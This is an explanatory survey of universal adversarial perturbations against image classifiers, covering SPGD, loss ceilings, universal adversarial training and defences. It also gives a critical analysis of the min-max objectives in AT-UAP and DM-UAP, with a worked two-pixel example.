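# Min-max formulations for universal adversarial perturbations

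## What a universal adversarial perturbation is and how one is found

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small pattern of pixel changes that, when added to almost any image, alters an image classifier's prediction. Researchers compute UAPs mainly to measure how robust a classifier is. The usual method adjusts the pattern step by step to maximize the classifier's average error on a set of images. Min-max formulations deliberately make this harder. Before each adjustment, they slightly change the classifier's internal parameters, the images, or both to make the correct label easier to predict, and then adjust the pattern against the changed versions. This is meant to produce a pattern that also works on images and classifiers not used to compute it.

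### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

Here, an image classifier is a neural network f with many numerical parameters, its weights θ. It takes an image x, computes a score for each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. A loss function L combines the scores and the correct label y into one number, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights slightly the opposite way.

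An attacker can use the same method to change the image instead of the weights. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. In their example, adding noise too faint for a person to see makes a network label a photograph of a pig as an airliner. Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and Szegedy and colleagues first observed them in deep networks in 2013.

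A linear model shows why such small changes can matter. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, changing each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so these small effects can add up to a large shift. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights, so its effects mostly cancel and it seldom changes a prediction.

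### From one image to all images

Early attacks computed a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single perturbation could change the labels of nearly all images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current perturbation δ already changes. For each of the others, it uses DeepFool, a single-image attack, to find the smallest extra change that moves the image across the classifier's decision boundary. It adds that change to δ and shrinks the result back to the permitted size. The algorithm repeats its pass through the set until δ changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

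They computed δ from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 labels, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. It changed the predicted label on 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per label, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions on the validation set.

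To find out why one pattern works on thousands of unrelated photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the shape of the decision boundary. For each image they took the shortest vector that crosses the boundary, and found that these vectors lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space. Different images are therefore vulnerable in many of the same directions. A random vector drawn from the span of the 100 leading directions changed nearly 38% of predictions on new images, against about 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn from the whole space. The optimised UAP changed 85% of predictions at that length, so the shared subspace accounts for only part of the effect, and the choice of direction within it matters a good deal.

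### The budget, the fooling ratio and the threat settings

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that δ may make to any pixel value, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. It is usually 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or 10/255 on a scale of 0 to 1. This value comes from the 2016 experiments, where it was chosen to keep the pattern nearly invisible. Other tasks use somewhat different budgets. For example, *LAMP* (2026), which learns UAPs against models that take several images together with text, uses 12/255 because a larger budget made the pattern easier to see without much improving the attack.

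The standard score is the fooling ratio, the share of test images whose predicted label changes when δ is added. This is different from the error rate, although papers often describe a high fooling ratio as a high rate of misclassification. VGG16, a network that recurs in this literature, mislabels about 29% of the ImageNet validation images with no perturbation. The fooling ratio includes any of these images that δ moves to a different wrong label or to the right one. The fall in accuracy can therefore never exceed the fooling ratio and will normally be smaller.

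*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reported accuracy under attack instead for this reason, and remarked that the fooling ratio had become uncommon. But *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes the fooling ratio as the most widely adopted metric, and later work on UAPs has largely kept using it. Readers also need the accuracy figure to know how many correct predictions an attack turns into errors.

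Any result also depends on which model the attacker could access. The attacker computes δ on a surrogate model and tests it on a target model. These are the same model in the white-box setting and different models in the transfer setting, where the attacker relies on δ also fooling the target. In the 2016 experiments, a perturbation computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the other tested networks on at least 53% of images, while one computed on GoogLeNet fooled GoogLeNet on 78.9% of images and the others on only 39% to 46%.

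According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case and see whether a proposed defence works. NIST adds that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attacks and then broken by stronger ones. A low fooling ratio is therefore evidence of robustness only if the optimiser used to find the perturbation was strong. Strong UAPs are also useful for building defences, since some defences train the model on perturbed images so that it learns to resist them.

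Transfer matters when the attacker cannot inspect the target model. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who attaches a printed patch to roadside infrastructure without knowing which model a passing vehicle runs. It also notes that nobody had previously tested universal attacks on driving systems of this type.

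### The average-loss objective and SPGD

The DeepFool-based algorithm is slow, because it handles one image at a time and solves a small optimisation problem for each. Shafahi and colleagues replaced it with a single objective. Given n images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, find the δ that solves

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

The objective is to find the pattern within the budget that maximizes the average loss, with the weights and images held fixed. Later papers usually take yᵢ to be the model's prediction for the clean image, whether or not it is correct. This brings the objective closer to the fooling ratio, because raising the loss then means moving the model's output away from that prediction.

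The usual way to solve this problem is stochastic projected gradient ascent (SPGD). *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives typical settings of 10,000 images, batches of 250 and 20 passes through the data, which makes 800 updates. Each update has four steps.

1. Draw a minibatch of images and add the current δ to every one of them.
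2. Compute the average loss over the minibatch and its gradient with respect to δ. All the images share one δ, so this gradient is the average of the gradients for the separate images. It is large at a pixel only where the images broadly agree on which way that pixel should move, or where a few images have very large gradients.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient, multiply by a step size α, and add the result to δ. With α = 1/255, every pixel value in the pattern with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by one grey level.
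4. Clip each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. Ten steps in the same direction are enough to take a pixel from zero to the limit.

Taking the sign of the gradient discards the size of every entry, but it works much better than following the raw gradient. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, Shafahi and colleagues attacked a network with 95.2% clean accuracy under a perturbation budget of 8/255. Plain gradient steps reduced its accuracy to 42.56%, and sign steps reduced it to 13.79%. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry by its recent history, did about as well as the sign. Liu and colleagues show how discarding size can still cause problems. If a pixel's entry is 0.70 in one batch and −0.01 in the next, the two sign steps cancel exactly, even though the first entry is seventy times the size of the second. Their method, Stochastic Gradient Aggregation (SGA), sums gradients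 over several small batches before taking the sign.

Shafahi and colleagues' method reduced accuracy further than the older DeepFool-based algorithm and took much less time. Both methods made ten passes through the same 5,000 ImageNet images. On InceptionV1, whose clean validation accuracy is 69.7%, the DeepFool-based perturbation reduced accuracy to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds, while theirs reduced it to 19.8% in 482 seconds. On VGG16 the accuracies were 36.0% and 22.5%, and their method was about six times faster. SPGD became the standard baseline for later methods.

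### Why the loss needs a ceiling

The average-loss objective is flawed when L is cross-entropy, the standard training loss, because a single image can dominate the average. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the label y, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose there are ten images. One candidate δ raises the loss on one image to 60 and leaves the other nine at 0.1, for an average of 6.09. A second candidate raises the loss on all ten to 3, for an average of 3. At a loss of 3, the correct label has a probability of about 5%, so the classifier will usually choose another label. Maximizing the average loss therefore selects the first candidate, even though it fools the classifier on only one image and the second probably fools it on most of them.

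Shafahi and colleagues therefore replaced the loss on each image with min(loss, β), where β is a fixed ceiling. With β = 9, the value they used and later papers kept, the first candidate in the example averages 0.99 and the second still averages 3, so the ranking reverses. The clipped loss is also flat once the loss on an image passes 9, which happens when the model gives the image's label a probability below about one in 8,000. That image then contributes nothing to the next update of δ. In tests on the network Inception-V3, the attack was stronger with β = 9 than with no ceiling.

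Clipping limits losses that are too high, but it doesn't stop the gradient of cross-entropy from changing scale with the model's confidence and sometimes vanishing, a weakness that Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*. They use the logit loss, which is the negative of the label's raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Published comparisons mix the two losses, so a difference between two methods may come partly from the loss and not only from the idea under test.

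### What a fixed model and a few fixed images leave out

SPGD finds a δ that raises the average loss on the images and weights it was given. An evaluator wants δ to work on other images, and an attacker in the transfer setting also needs it to work on other weights. The objective has no term for either kind of generalization, so δ can raise the average loss by exploiting peculiarities of the sample or of the particular network.

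Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured both gaps in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025). When they cut the number of images from 10,000 to 500, the white-box fooling ratio of SPGD fell from 92.90% to 65.49% on VGG19 and from 90.33% to 18.87% on ResNet152.

Overfitting to the 500 images may be only part of the explanation. They list 20 passes in batches of 125, and if those settings applied to both set sizes, the perturbation was updated 80 times with the small set and 1,600 times with the large one. The ResNet152 perturbation from 500 images also did better on AlexNet (30.23%) than on ResNet152 itself, which looks more like an unfinished search than a close fit to one model. Shafahi and colleagues narrowed the difference in updates by making 100 passes with 500 images and only ten with their larger sets. They still found that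 the attack improved markedly once the images outnumbered the 1,000 labels. Having too few images therefore does seem to hurt, but probably by less than the ResNet152 figure suggests.

The gap between models remains even with plenty of data. Zhang and colleagues used SPGD to compute a perturbation on VGG16 from all 10,000 images. It fooled VGG16 on 92.81% of the validation set, the closely related VGG19 on 83.18%, GoogLeNet and ResNet152 on about 44% each, and AlexNet on 40.67%.

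There are two diagnoses, which suggest different remedies. Li and colleagues blame the limited sample of data, from which a UAP learns brittle features. These patterns sway the network on the sampled images, but a small opposing change can cancel them. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the problem to fitting δ to a single fixed setting of the model's weights, as every earlier method did.

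## The min-max problem of adversarial training and its reversal

Li and colleagues respond to this problem by changing the images before each update of δ, and Zhang and colleagues change the model's weights as well. Both methods adapt adversarial training, long the most common defence against adversarial examples, which trains a classifier on images that an attack has just modified to make it fail. The min-max attacks reverse the roles by training δ against changes meant to make δ fail.

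### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on unmodified images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

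Here ηᵢ is a perturbation for image i alone, unlike the shared δ. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand that attack. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940, and other researchers had already trained networks on adversarial examples. The formula gave that practice a precise goal, which is to make the loss low for every permitted perturbation so that no permitted attack can succeed.

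Training alternates between the two problems. Each minibatch goes through three steps.

1. Start each image at a random point within the budget.
2. Take several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name here raises the loss. It uses the same sign-and-clip update as SPGD, but on each image separately. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2 grey levels with ε = 8.
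3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the modified images, and take one ordinary training step.

The third step treats the modified images as fixed data, even though they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the evidence for the procedure is empirical. The loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. An isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist, but gradient attacks seem unlikely to find it.

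On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained this way classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Networks trained against a one-step attack with a large budget learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to PGD, which is stronger. PGD was sometimes too strong for small networks to learn from, and they predicted the same class for every image.

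### One perturbation against a model in training

In the universal version, the maximum moves outside the average, because the attacker has to use one δ for every image:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

This restriction can only weaken the attacker. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove that the worst-case universal loss lies between the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss with a separate perturbation for each image. Per-image adversarial training therefore protects against UAPs too, but it trains the model against much stronger attacks than UAPs and considerably reduces clean accuracy.

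*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) points out that the universal problem is harder to solve directly. The per-image maximum splits into a separate small problem for each image, while the universal maximum involves a single perturbation shared by all the images. Computing a new UAP from thousands of images before every weight update would take far too long, so some early defences fine-tuned the model on UAPs computed in advance. This helped only slightly, and Mummadi and colleagues think the model probably overfitted to this fixed set.

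Shafahi and colleagues refine a single δ throughout training. In their alternating method, each minibatch produces two updates. The first adds the current δ to the images and moves the weights to lower the loss. The second recomputes the gradient with the new weights, moves every entry of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result. Since ε is also the limit on the size of each entry, a single update can take an entry from zero to the limit. Each update needs its own gradient calculation, which doubles the training time. Their simultaneous method gets both gradients from one calculation and applies the updates together, which adds almost no training time.

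They then attacked the finished models with new UAPs. The CIFAR-10 models are wide residual networks with ε = 8, and the ImageNet models are AlexNets with ε = 10.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under UAP | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, under UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal, alternating | 93.5% | 91.8% | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, simultaneous | 93.5% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 28.3% |

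Per-image PGD training also reached 86.1% accuracy under a UAP on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was only 87.25% and it took about four times as much computation as the alternating method. The alternating method protects against a narrower range of attacks, and its model's accuracy fell to 17.2% under a 20-step per-image attack.

Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a δ updated one step at a time could keep up with the changing weights. Their method, shared adversarial training, computes new perturbations for every minibatch, each shared by a group of images. With a minibatch of 128 and groups of 64, PGD computes two perturbations, each raising the average loss of its group. A group size of one gives ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups bring the training loss closer to the universal worst case. The method takes as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

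They measured robustness as the smallest ε at which they found a UAP that made the model misclassify 75% of images. Shared adversarial training raised this from 14.9 to 44.1 grey levels on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to about 90%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, robustness rose from 8.4 to 25.6, and clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. These figures are upper bounds on true robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller ε. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training came within about 5 grey levels of the shared version at the same clean accuracy, so most of the gain there came from adversarial training itself rather than from sharing.

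Later evidence suggests that a single, gradually updated δ keeps up fairly well. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented the method of Shafahi and colleagues in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*. On a similar CIFAR-10 network, they measured 89.8% accuracy under a UAP, compared with 20.2% after ordinary training.

### Later defences against UAPs

Benz and colleagues also found that training with one δ has a weakness, because a UAP doesn't affect all classes equally. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a UAP lowered accuracy on every class except birds. They therefore kept a separate δ for each class during training, which raised accuracy under a UAP from 89.8% to 94.8%, just below the clean accuracy of 94.9%. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes another class-based method, which saves time by running the inner and outer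 loops in parallel.

These accuracies hold only for the attacks the researchers tried. Xu and Singh instead train networks so that a verifier can prove their resistance to UAPs. For each image, their method takes the perturbations that fool the network on the other images in the minibatch, and computes an upper bound on the loss in a small box around each one. It leaves out the image's own perturbation, because a perturbation that works on only one image isn't universal. Their method reached a certified accuracy of 35.62%, against 1.51% for universal adversarial training. The second figure means that the verifier could prove almost none of that model's robustness, not that attacks would succeed on the other 98% of images.

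A more recent defence repairs a model that has already been trained. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) found that targeted UAPs, which push images towards a class the attacker chooses, lower the entropy of activity in the network's deep layers. This suggests that a few strong features dominate the prediction. The inner step of their method modifies each image to lower that entropy, instead of raising the loss directly. The outer step trains the network to label the modified images correctly. The method needs no UAPs and at most 5% of the training data.

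Across seven networks, the attack's average success rate fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. Untargeted PGD fine-tuning with the same number of steps left the success rate at 45.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 16.8 points. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness, brought the success rate down to 2.2% but reduced clean accuracy by 11 points.

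Sun and colleagues appear to have computed their UAPs on the original networks and reused them on the repaired ones. An attacker with access to a repaired network would compute a new UAP, which might work better. Sun and colleagues tested five kinds of attack, including SGA, but none that changes the images or weights before updating δ. Their results therefore don't show how well the repaired networks would withstand min-max attacks.

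The loss of clean accuracy remains a general problem. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), which studies networks that many downstream models reuse, describes earlier defences as unable to improve robustness without it.

### Moving the weights as well as the images

Adversarial training can also overfit. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images. This gap tended to be smaller when the loss was flat around the trained weights, meaning that small changes to the weights raised it only a little. The proposed remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), therefore trains the network against a harmful change v to its own weights as well as harmful changes to the images:

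min over θ of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ; θ + v), yᵢ)

subject to ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ for every layer l

For each minibatch, PGD first modifies the images. One gradient step then finds a weight perturbation v that raises the loss on them. The method computes the training gradient at θ + v, applies the update, and then subtracts v. All the images in the minibatch share v, so, like a UAP, it has to raise the loss across many images at once.

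The second line of the formula limits the change in each layer's weights to a fraction γ of their norm. A single absolute limit would suit some layers and not others, because their weights differ in scale. These scales are also partly arbitrary, since multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged in a network with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The relative limit adjusts to such rescaling.

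With γ = 0.005, AWP raised the accuracy of a TRADES-trained network on CIFAR-10 from 53.08% to 56.17% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four per-image attacks. In the default setting, it adds about 8% to training time. The direction of the weight change matters a great deal, since random changes brought almost no benefit at any size up to γ = 0.3 and began to do harm at γ = 0.6.

### The attacker's version

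The table compares the defences with Li and colleagues' method, AT-UAP, and Zhang and colleagues' method, DM-UAP.

| Method | Who trains what | What moves against it | Effect of that move on the correct label's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Defender trains the weights | Each image | Raises it |
| Universal adversarial training | Defender trains the weights | One δ for all images | Raises it |
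| AWP | Defender trains the weights | Each image, then the weights | Raises it |
| AT-UAP | Attacker trains δ | Each image | Lowers it |
| DM-UAP | Attacker trains δ | The weights, then each image | Lowers it |

Both the defender and the attacker make training harder because they have a limited sample but want a result that holds beyond it. A defender who trains only against a weak attack can end up with a defence that works only against that attack, as the one-step experiments showed. For the attacker, the equivalent of a weak attack is an image that already lies close to the decision boundary. Almost any pattern would change its label, so training on it does little to improve δ. Moving the image to where the model assigns the correct label more confidence makes the label harder to change. Changing the model's weights is meant to stop δ from relying on their exact values. The difficulty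 must be limited here too, and DM-UAP starts with small neighbourhoods and enlarges them during training.

The analogy is weaker in what the inner problem represents. In adversarial training it represents a real threat, since an attacker can modify the input to a deployed model. The inner steps of AT-UAP and DM-UAP don't imitate the defences used against UAPs, such as retraining models and filtering images. In DM-UAP, the neighbourhoods stand in for images and models that the attacker hasn't seen. A network with a different architecture doesn't lie in any neighbourhood of the surrogate's weights, so success against nearby weights can't guarantee transfer. AWP is a closer parallel than ordinary adversarial training, because its weight changes don't represent a real threat either and serve only to improve generalization. But the AWP paper supports its design with a mathematical bound on the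 generalization gap, while Zhang and colleagues rely on intuition and experiments.

DM-UAP also limits its weight changes by a single absolute radius, ρ. The rescaling argument applies here too, so two networks that make identical predictions can have different sets of neighbours within the same ρ. The same ρ may therefore allow weight changes that make one surrogate much harder to fool than another.

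The largest difference is whether the inner step depends on the outer variable. In adversarial training, PGD searches for the perturbation that maximizes the loss at the defender's current weights. AT-UAP and DM-UAP lower the loss on the images before adding δ, so their inner step doesn't depend on δ. If it found the weights and images with the lowest loss under δ, a high loss there would mean a high loss throughout the neighbourhood. Because the inner step leaves out δ, a high loss at the point it finds doesn't guarantee a high loss elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

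DM-UAP's weight step is in effect a short period of ordinary training on a clean minibatch. It only makes the model fit the clean images better, and the method then discards the weight changes. Universal adversarial training also updates the weights to lower the loss, but it does so on images that contain δ and keeps the updates, so the model learns to resist δ.

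## Writing the attacker's objective: moving the images, the model or both

Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's problem in four versions (equations 2 to 5 in their paper). In each, the attacker looks for one δ within the budget that maximizes an average loss. The versions differ only in the weights and images at which the attacker measures that loss.

### Four versions of the objective

The starting point is the average-loss objective that SPGD solves:

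max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

As before, θ is the trained weights and xᵢ is a training image. Zhang and colleagues fix yᵢ as the original model's prediction for the clean image, even when the weights or images change. If the original model mistakes a wolf for a husky, the inner step therefore makes "husky" easier to predict.

The second version moves the images and keeps the weights fixed. It is Zhang and colleagues' rendering of AT-UAP:

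max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ* + δ; θ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ* minimizes L(f(x′; θ), yᵢ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r

Here x′ is any candidate image within distance r of the original, and xᵢ* is the candidate with the lowest loss on the label yᵢ. Each image has its own xᵢ*.

The third version moves the weights and keeps the images fixed:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ*), yᵢ)

where θ* minimizes (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ′), yᵢ) over all θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ

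Now θ′ is any set of weights within distance ρ of the trained ones. All the images share one θ*.

The fourth version, used by DM-UAP, moves both:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ* + δ; θ*), yᵢ)

where θ* and x₁*, …, xₙ* together minimize (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ′; θ′), yᵢ) over ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ and ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r

In this joint problem, the best choice of weights depends on the moved images, and vice versa. DM-UAP approximates the solution by moving the weights first and then the images.

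The joint version includes the other three as special cases. A radius of zero allows only the original value, so ρ = 0 gives θ* = θ and r = 0 gives xᵢ* = xᵢ.

| Objective | Equation in the DM-UAP paper | Weight radius ρ | Image radius r | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model and images | 2 | 0 | 0 | SPGD |
| Moved images | 3 | 0 | Above 0 | AT-UAP |
| Moved weights | 4 | Above 0 | 0 | DM-UAP without its image step |
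| Both moved | 5 | Above 0 | Above 0 | DM-UAP |

In principle, this makes the methods easy to compare, because an experimenter can set one radius at a time to zero and change nothing else. The published AT-UAP results are not quite that controlled, because the original method has features that the second version leaves out.

### The original AT-UAP objective

Li and colleagues measure the image move by its Euclidean length and allow a length of 4 when they train on real images. This is very small for pixel values on a 0-to-255 scale. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so a move of length 4 spread evenly would change each value by about a hundredth of a grey level. By comparison, a δ with every entry at the limit of 10 has a length of about 3,880. The inner step moves the image in a direction suited to the network, so the move has more effect than its length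 suggests, but the training images remain almost identical to the originals.

AT-UAP also works without any real images. In that case each xᵢ is a uniform grey image with a little random noise, yᵢ is a random label, and the radius is 20. The inner step then creates the training data by turning each grey image into one that the network confidently assigns to its random label, whereas with photographs it makes each image slightly easier to classify.

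The loss combines the logit loss with a term that Li and colleagues call a consistency regularizer, which encourages δ to produce similar outputs on different images. They take the network's scores for each of m images in a batch, scale each list of scores to length 1, and place the lists side by side as the columns of a matrix A. The regularizer is

log det(AᵀA)

The determinant is the square of the volume that the m columns span. For two images, it equals sin²φ, where φ is the angle between their score lists. Its logarithm is 0 at 90 degrees, −0.29 at 60 degrees and −3.5 at 10 degrees. A low value means that the network gives nearly the same pattern of scores to different images once they contain δ.

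Li and colleagues add this regularizer to the logit loss with a weight of 0.05. They explain that they want to minimize the regularizer, while the attacker wants to maximize the logit loss. An implementation that uses a single maximization therefore has to subtract the regularizer, although the printed formula adds it.

### An inner problem without δ

In the second, third and fourth versions, δ appears only in the outer loss, so the inner problem has the same answer for every δ.

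An attacker could therefore compute the optimal weights θ* and all the optimal images xᵢ* once, then use them as a fixed training set for δ, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. This would be the SPGD problem with a different model and different images. In practice, DM-UAP solves the inner problem again for each minibatch and enlarges the neighbourhoods as training goes on, so δ is trained against a changing series of models. But those changes depend on the minibatch and the schedule, not on δ.

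That is why these objectives are not maximin problems in the strict sense. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, describe such problems as sequential games, in which the second player sees the first player's choice and adjusts to it. For a UAP, the strict version would be

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of min over ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ and ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r of (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ′ + δ; θ′), yᵢ)

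The only difference is the δ inside the minimum, so each candidate δ is tested against the weights and images most resistant to it. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) uses an objective of this responsive kind for attacks on single images, with the surrogate's weights adjusting to the current perturbation.

AT-UAP is harder to classify from its formulas alone. Li and colleagues state an objective with δ inside the inner minimum, which makes it a true maximin problem over images. But their update for the images uses the gradient of the loss at the image without δ. The image updates therefore don't respond to δ as the stated objective requires, and the method that produced their results solves the second version above.

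Work on two-level optimization describes the gap more exactly. In a two-level problem, a "follower" solves its own problem with the "leader's" decision as a parameter (Pujara and Sinha, 2025, *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*). Such a problem becomes an ordinary min-max problem when the two levels have exactly opposite objectives (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*). The objectives of AT-UAP and DM-UAP fail this condition because one side's loss includes δ and the other's doesn't. They also lack the dependence that makes a problem two-level, since they are two optimization problems in sequence, with the solution of one serving as data for the other.

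Giving the attacker and defender different objectives is not in itself a defect. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) do so deliberately in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, and their method matches the robustness of standard adversarial training without its overfitting. However, their formulation still has two levels, so the inner solution depends on the outer choice.

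Because the inner step leaves out δ, the loss on a DM-UAP training curve can be much higher than the loss that δ guarantees across the neighbourhood. The step is also not guaranteed to make the attack harder, since weights that fit clean images better could, in principle, be easier to fool once δ is added. An opponent that responds to δ never makes the attack easier, because it can always keep the original weights and images.

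Ties in the inner problem also matter in DM-UAP, because two sets of weights can have the same loss on clean images and very different losses under δ. In a strict maximin problem, two sets of weights that are equally good for the opponent are equally bad for the attacker, so it makes no difference which one the opponent uses. Pujara and Sinha explain that a two-level problem with several inner solutions is incomplete until someone specifies whether the follower (here, the opponent) picks the one that helps the leader (the attacker) most or least. Abolfazli, Sharifi and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization*, note that most recent work avoids this by assuming a strongly convex inner problem, which has a single solution. That assumption doesn't hold for DM-UAP, because the loss of a deep network is not convex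 in its weights. The optimizer's step size and number of steps therefore affect which of the nearly tied weights are used, which in effect makes these settings part of the objective.

### An example with two pixels

A classifier with two pixels and two weights is small enough to solve by hand. Its score is θ·(x + δ), and the predicted label stays the same as long as the score is positive. As in AT-UAP's logit loss, the loss is minus the score, so the attacker tries to lower the score. The image is x = (1, 1), each entry of δ can be at most 0.5 in size, and the weights can move a distance of up to ρ = 1.

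When the weights are known, the best δ moves each pixel by the full 0.5 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. For θ = (2, −0.5), this gives δ = (−0.5, +0.5), which lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.25.

If the weights move first, without δ, the score on the clean image rises fastest when they move in the direction of the image. This adds 1/√2, or about 0.71, to each weight and gives θ* = (2.71, 0.21). The second weight has changed sign, so the best δ against the moved model is (−0.5, −0.5). Compared with the first δ, it lowers the moved model's score from 1.66 to 1.46 but raises the original model's score from 0.25 to 0.75.

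A model that responds to δ moves in the direction of x + δ instead of x, which adds exactly the length of x + δ to the original score. The attacker in the strict problem therefore has to keep both the original model's score and the length of x + δ low. With these weights the best choice is again (−0.5, −0.5), which shrinks the image to (0.5, 0.5). This points in the same direction as (1, 1), so the model makes the same move whether or not it responds to δ, and the simpler method happens to find the true maximin solution here.

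It no longer does so if the second weight is a little more negative. With θ = (2, −0.8), moving the weights without δ gives θ* = (2.71, −0.09). The second weight stays negative, so the attacker keeps δ = (−0.5, +0.5), the same as with no move. But this δ enlarges the second pixel from 1 to 1.5, so a responding model can put most of its move into the second weight, raising it by 0.95 to +0.15 and reaching a score of 1.38. The true maximin choice is δ = (−0.5, −0.33), which limits the responding model's score to 1.30.

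| Original weights | δ | Score of original model | Score of model moved without δ | Score of model that responds to δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −0.5) | (−0.5, +0.5) | 0.25 | 1.66 | 1.83 |
| (2, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| (2, −0.8) | (−0.5, +0.5) | −0.20 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| (2, −0.8) | (−0.5, −0.33) | 0.47 | 1.29 | 1.30 |

The third row shows how the training loss can mislead. An attacker who moved the weights without δ would see a score of 1.21 and might take it as the worst case, although a model within the same distance scores 1.38.

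The order of play isn't the cause either. In this example the score is linear in δ and linear in the weights, so the minimax theorem applies and both orders give 1.30. If the opponent commits in advance to the weights (2.6, 0), no permitted δ brings the score below 1.30. Jin and colleagues stress that order usually does matter in machine learning, because the losses are neither convex nor concave. DM-UAP's objective selects the nearby weights that best fit the clean image, (2.71, −0.09), and these resist the attack less well than (2.6, 0).

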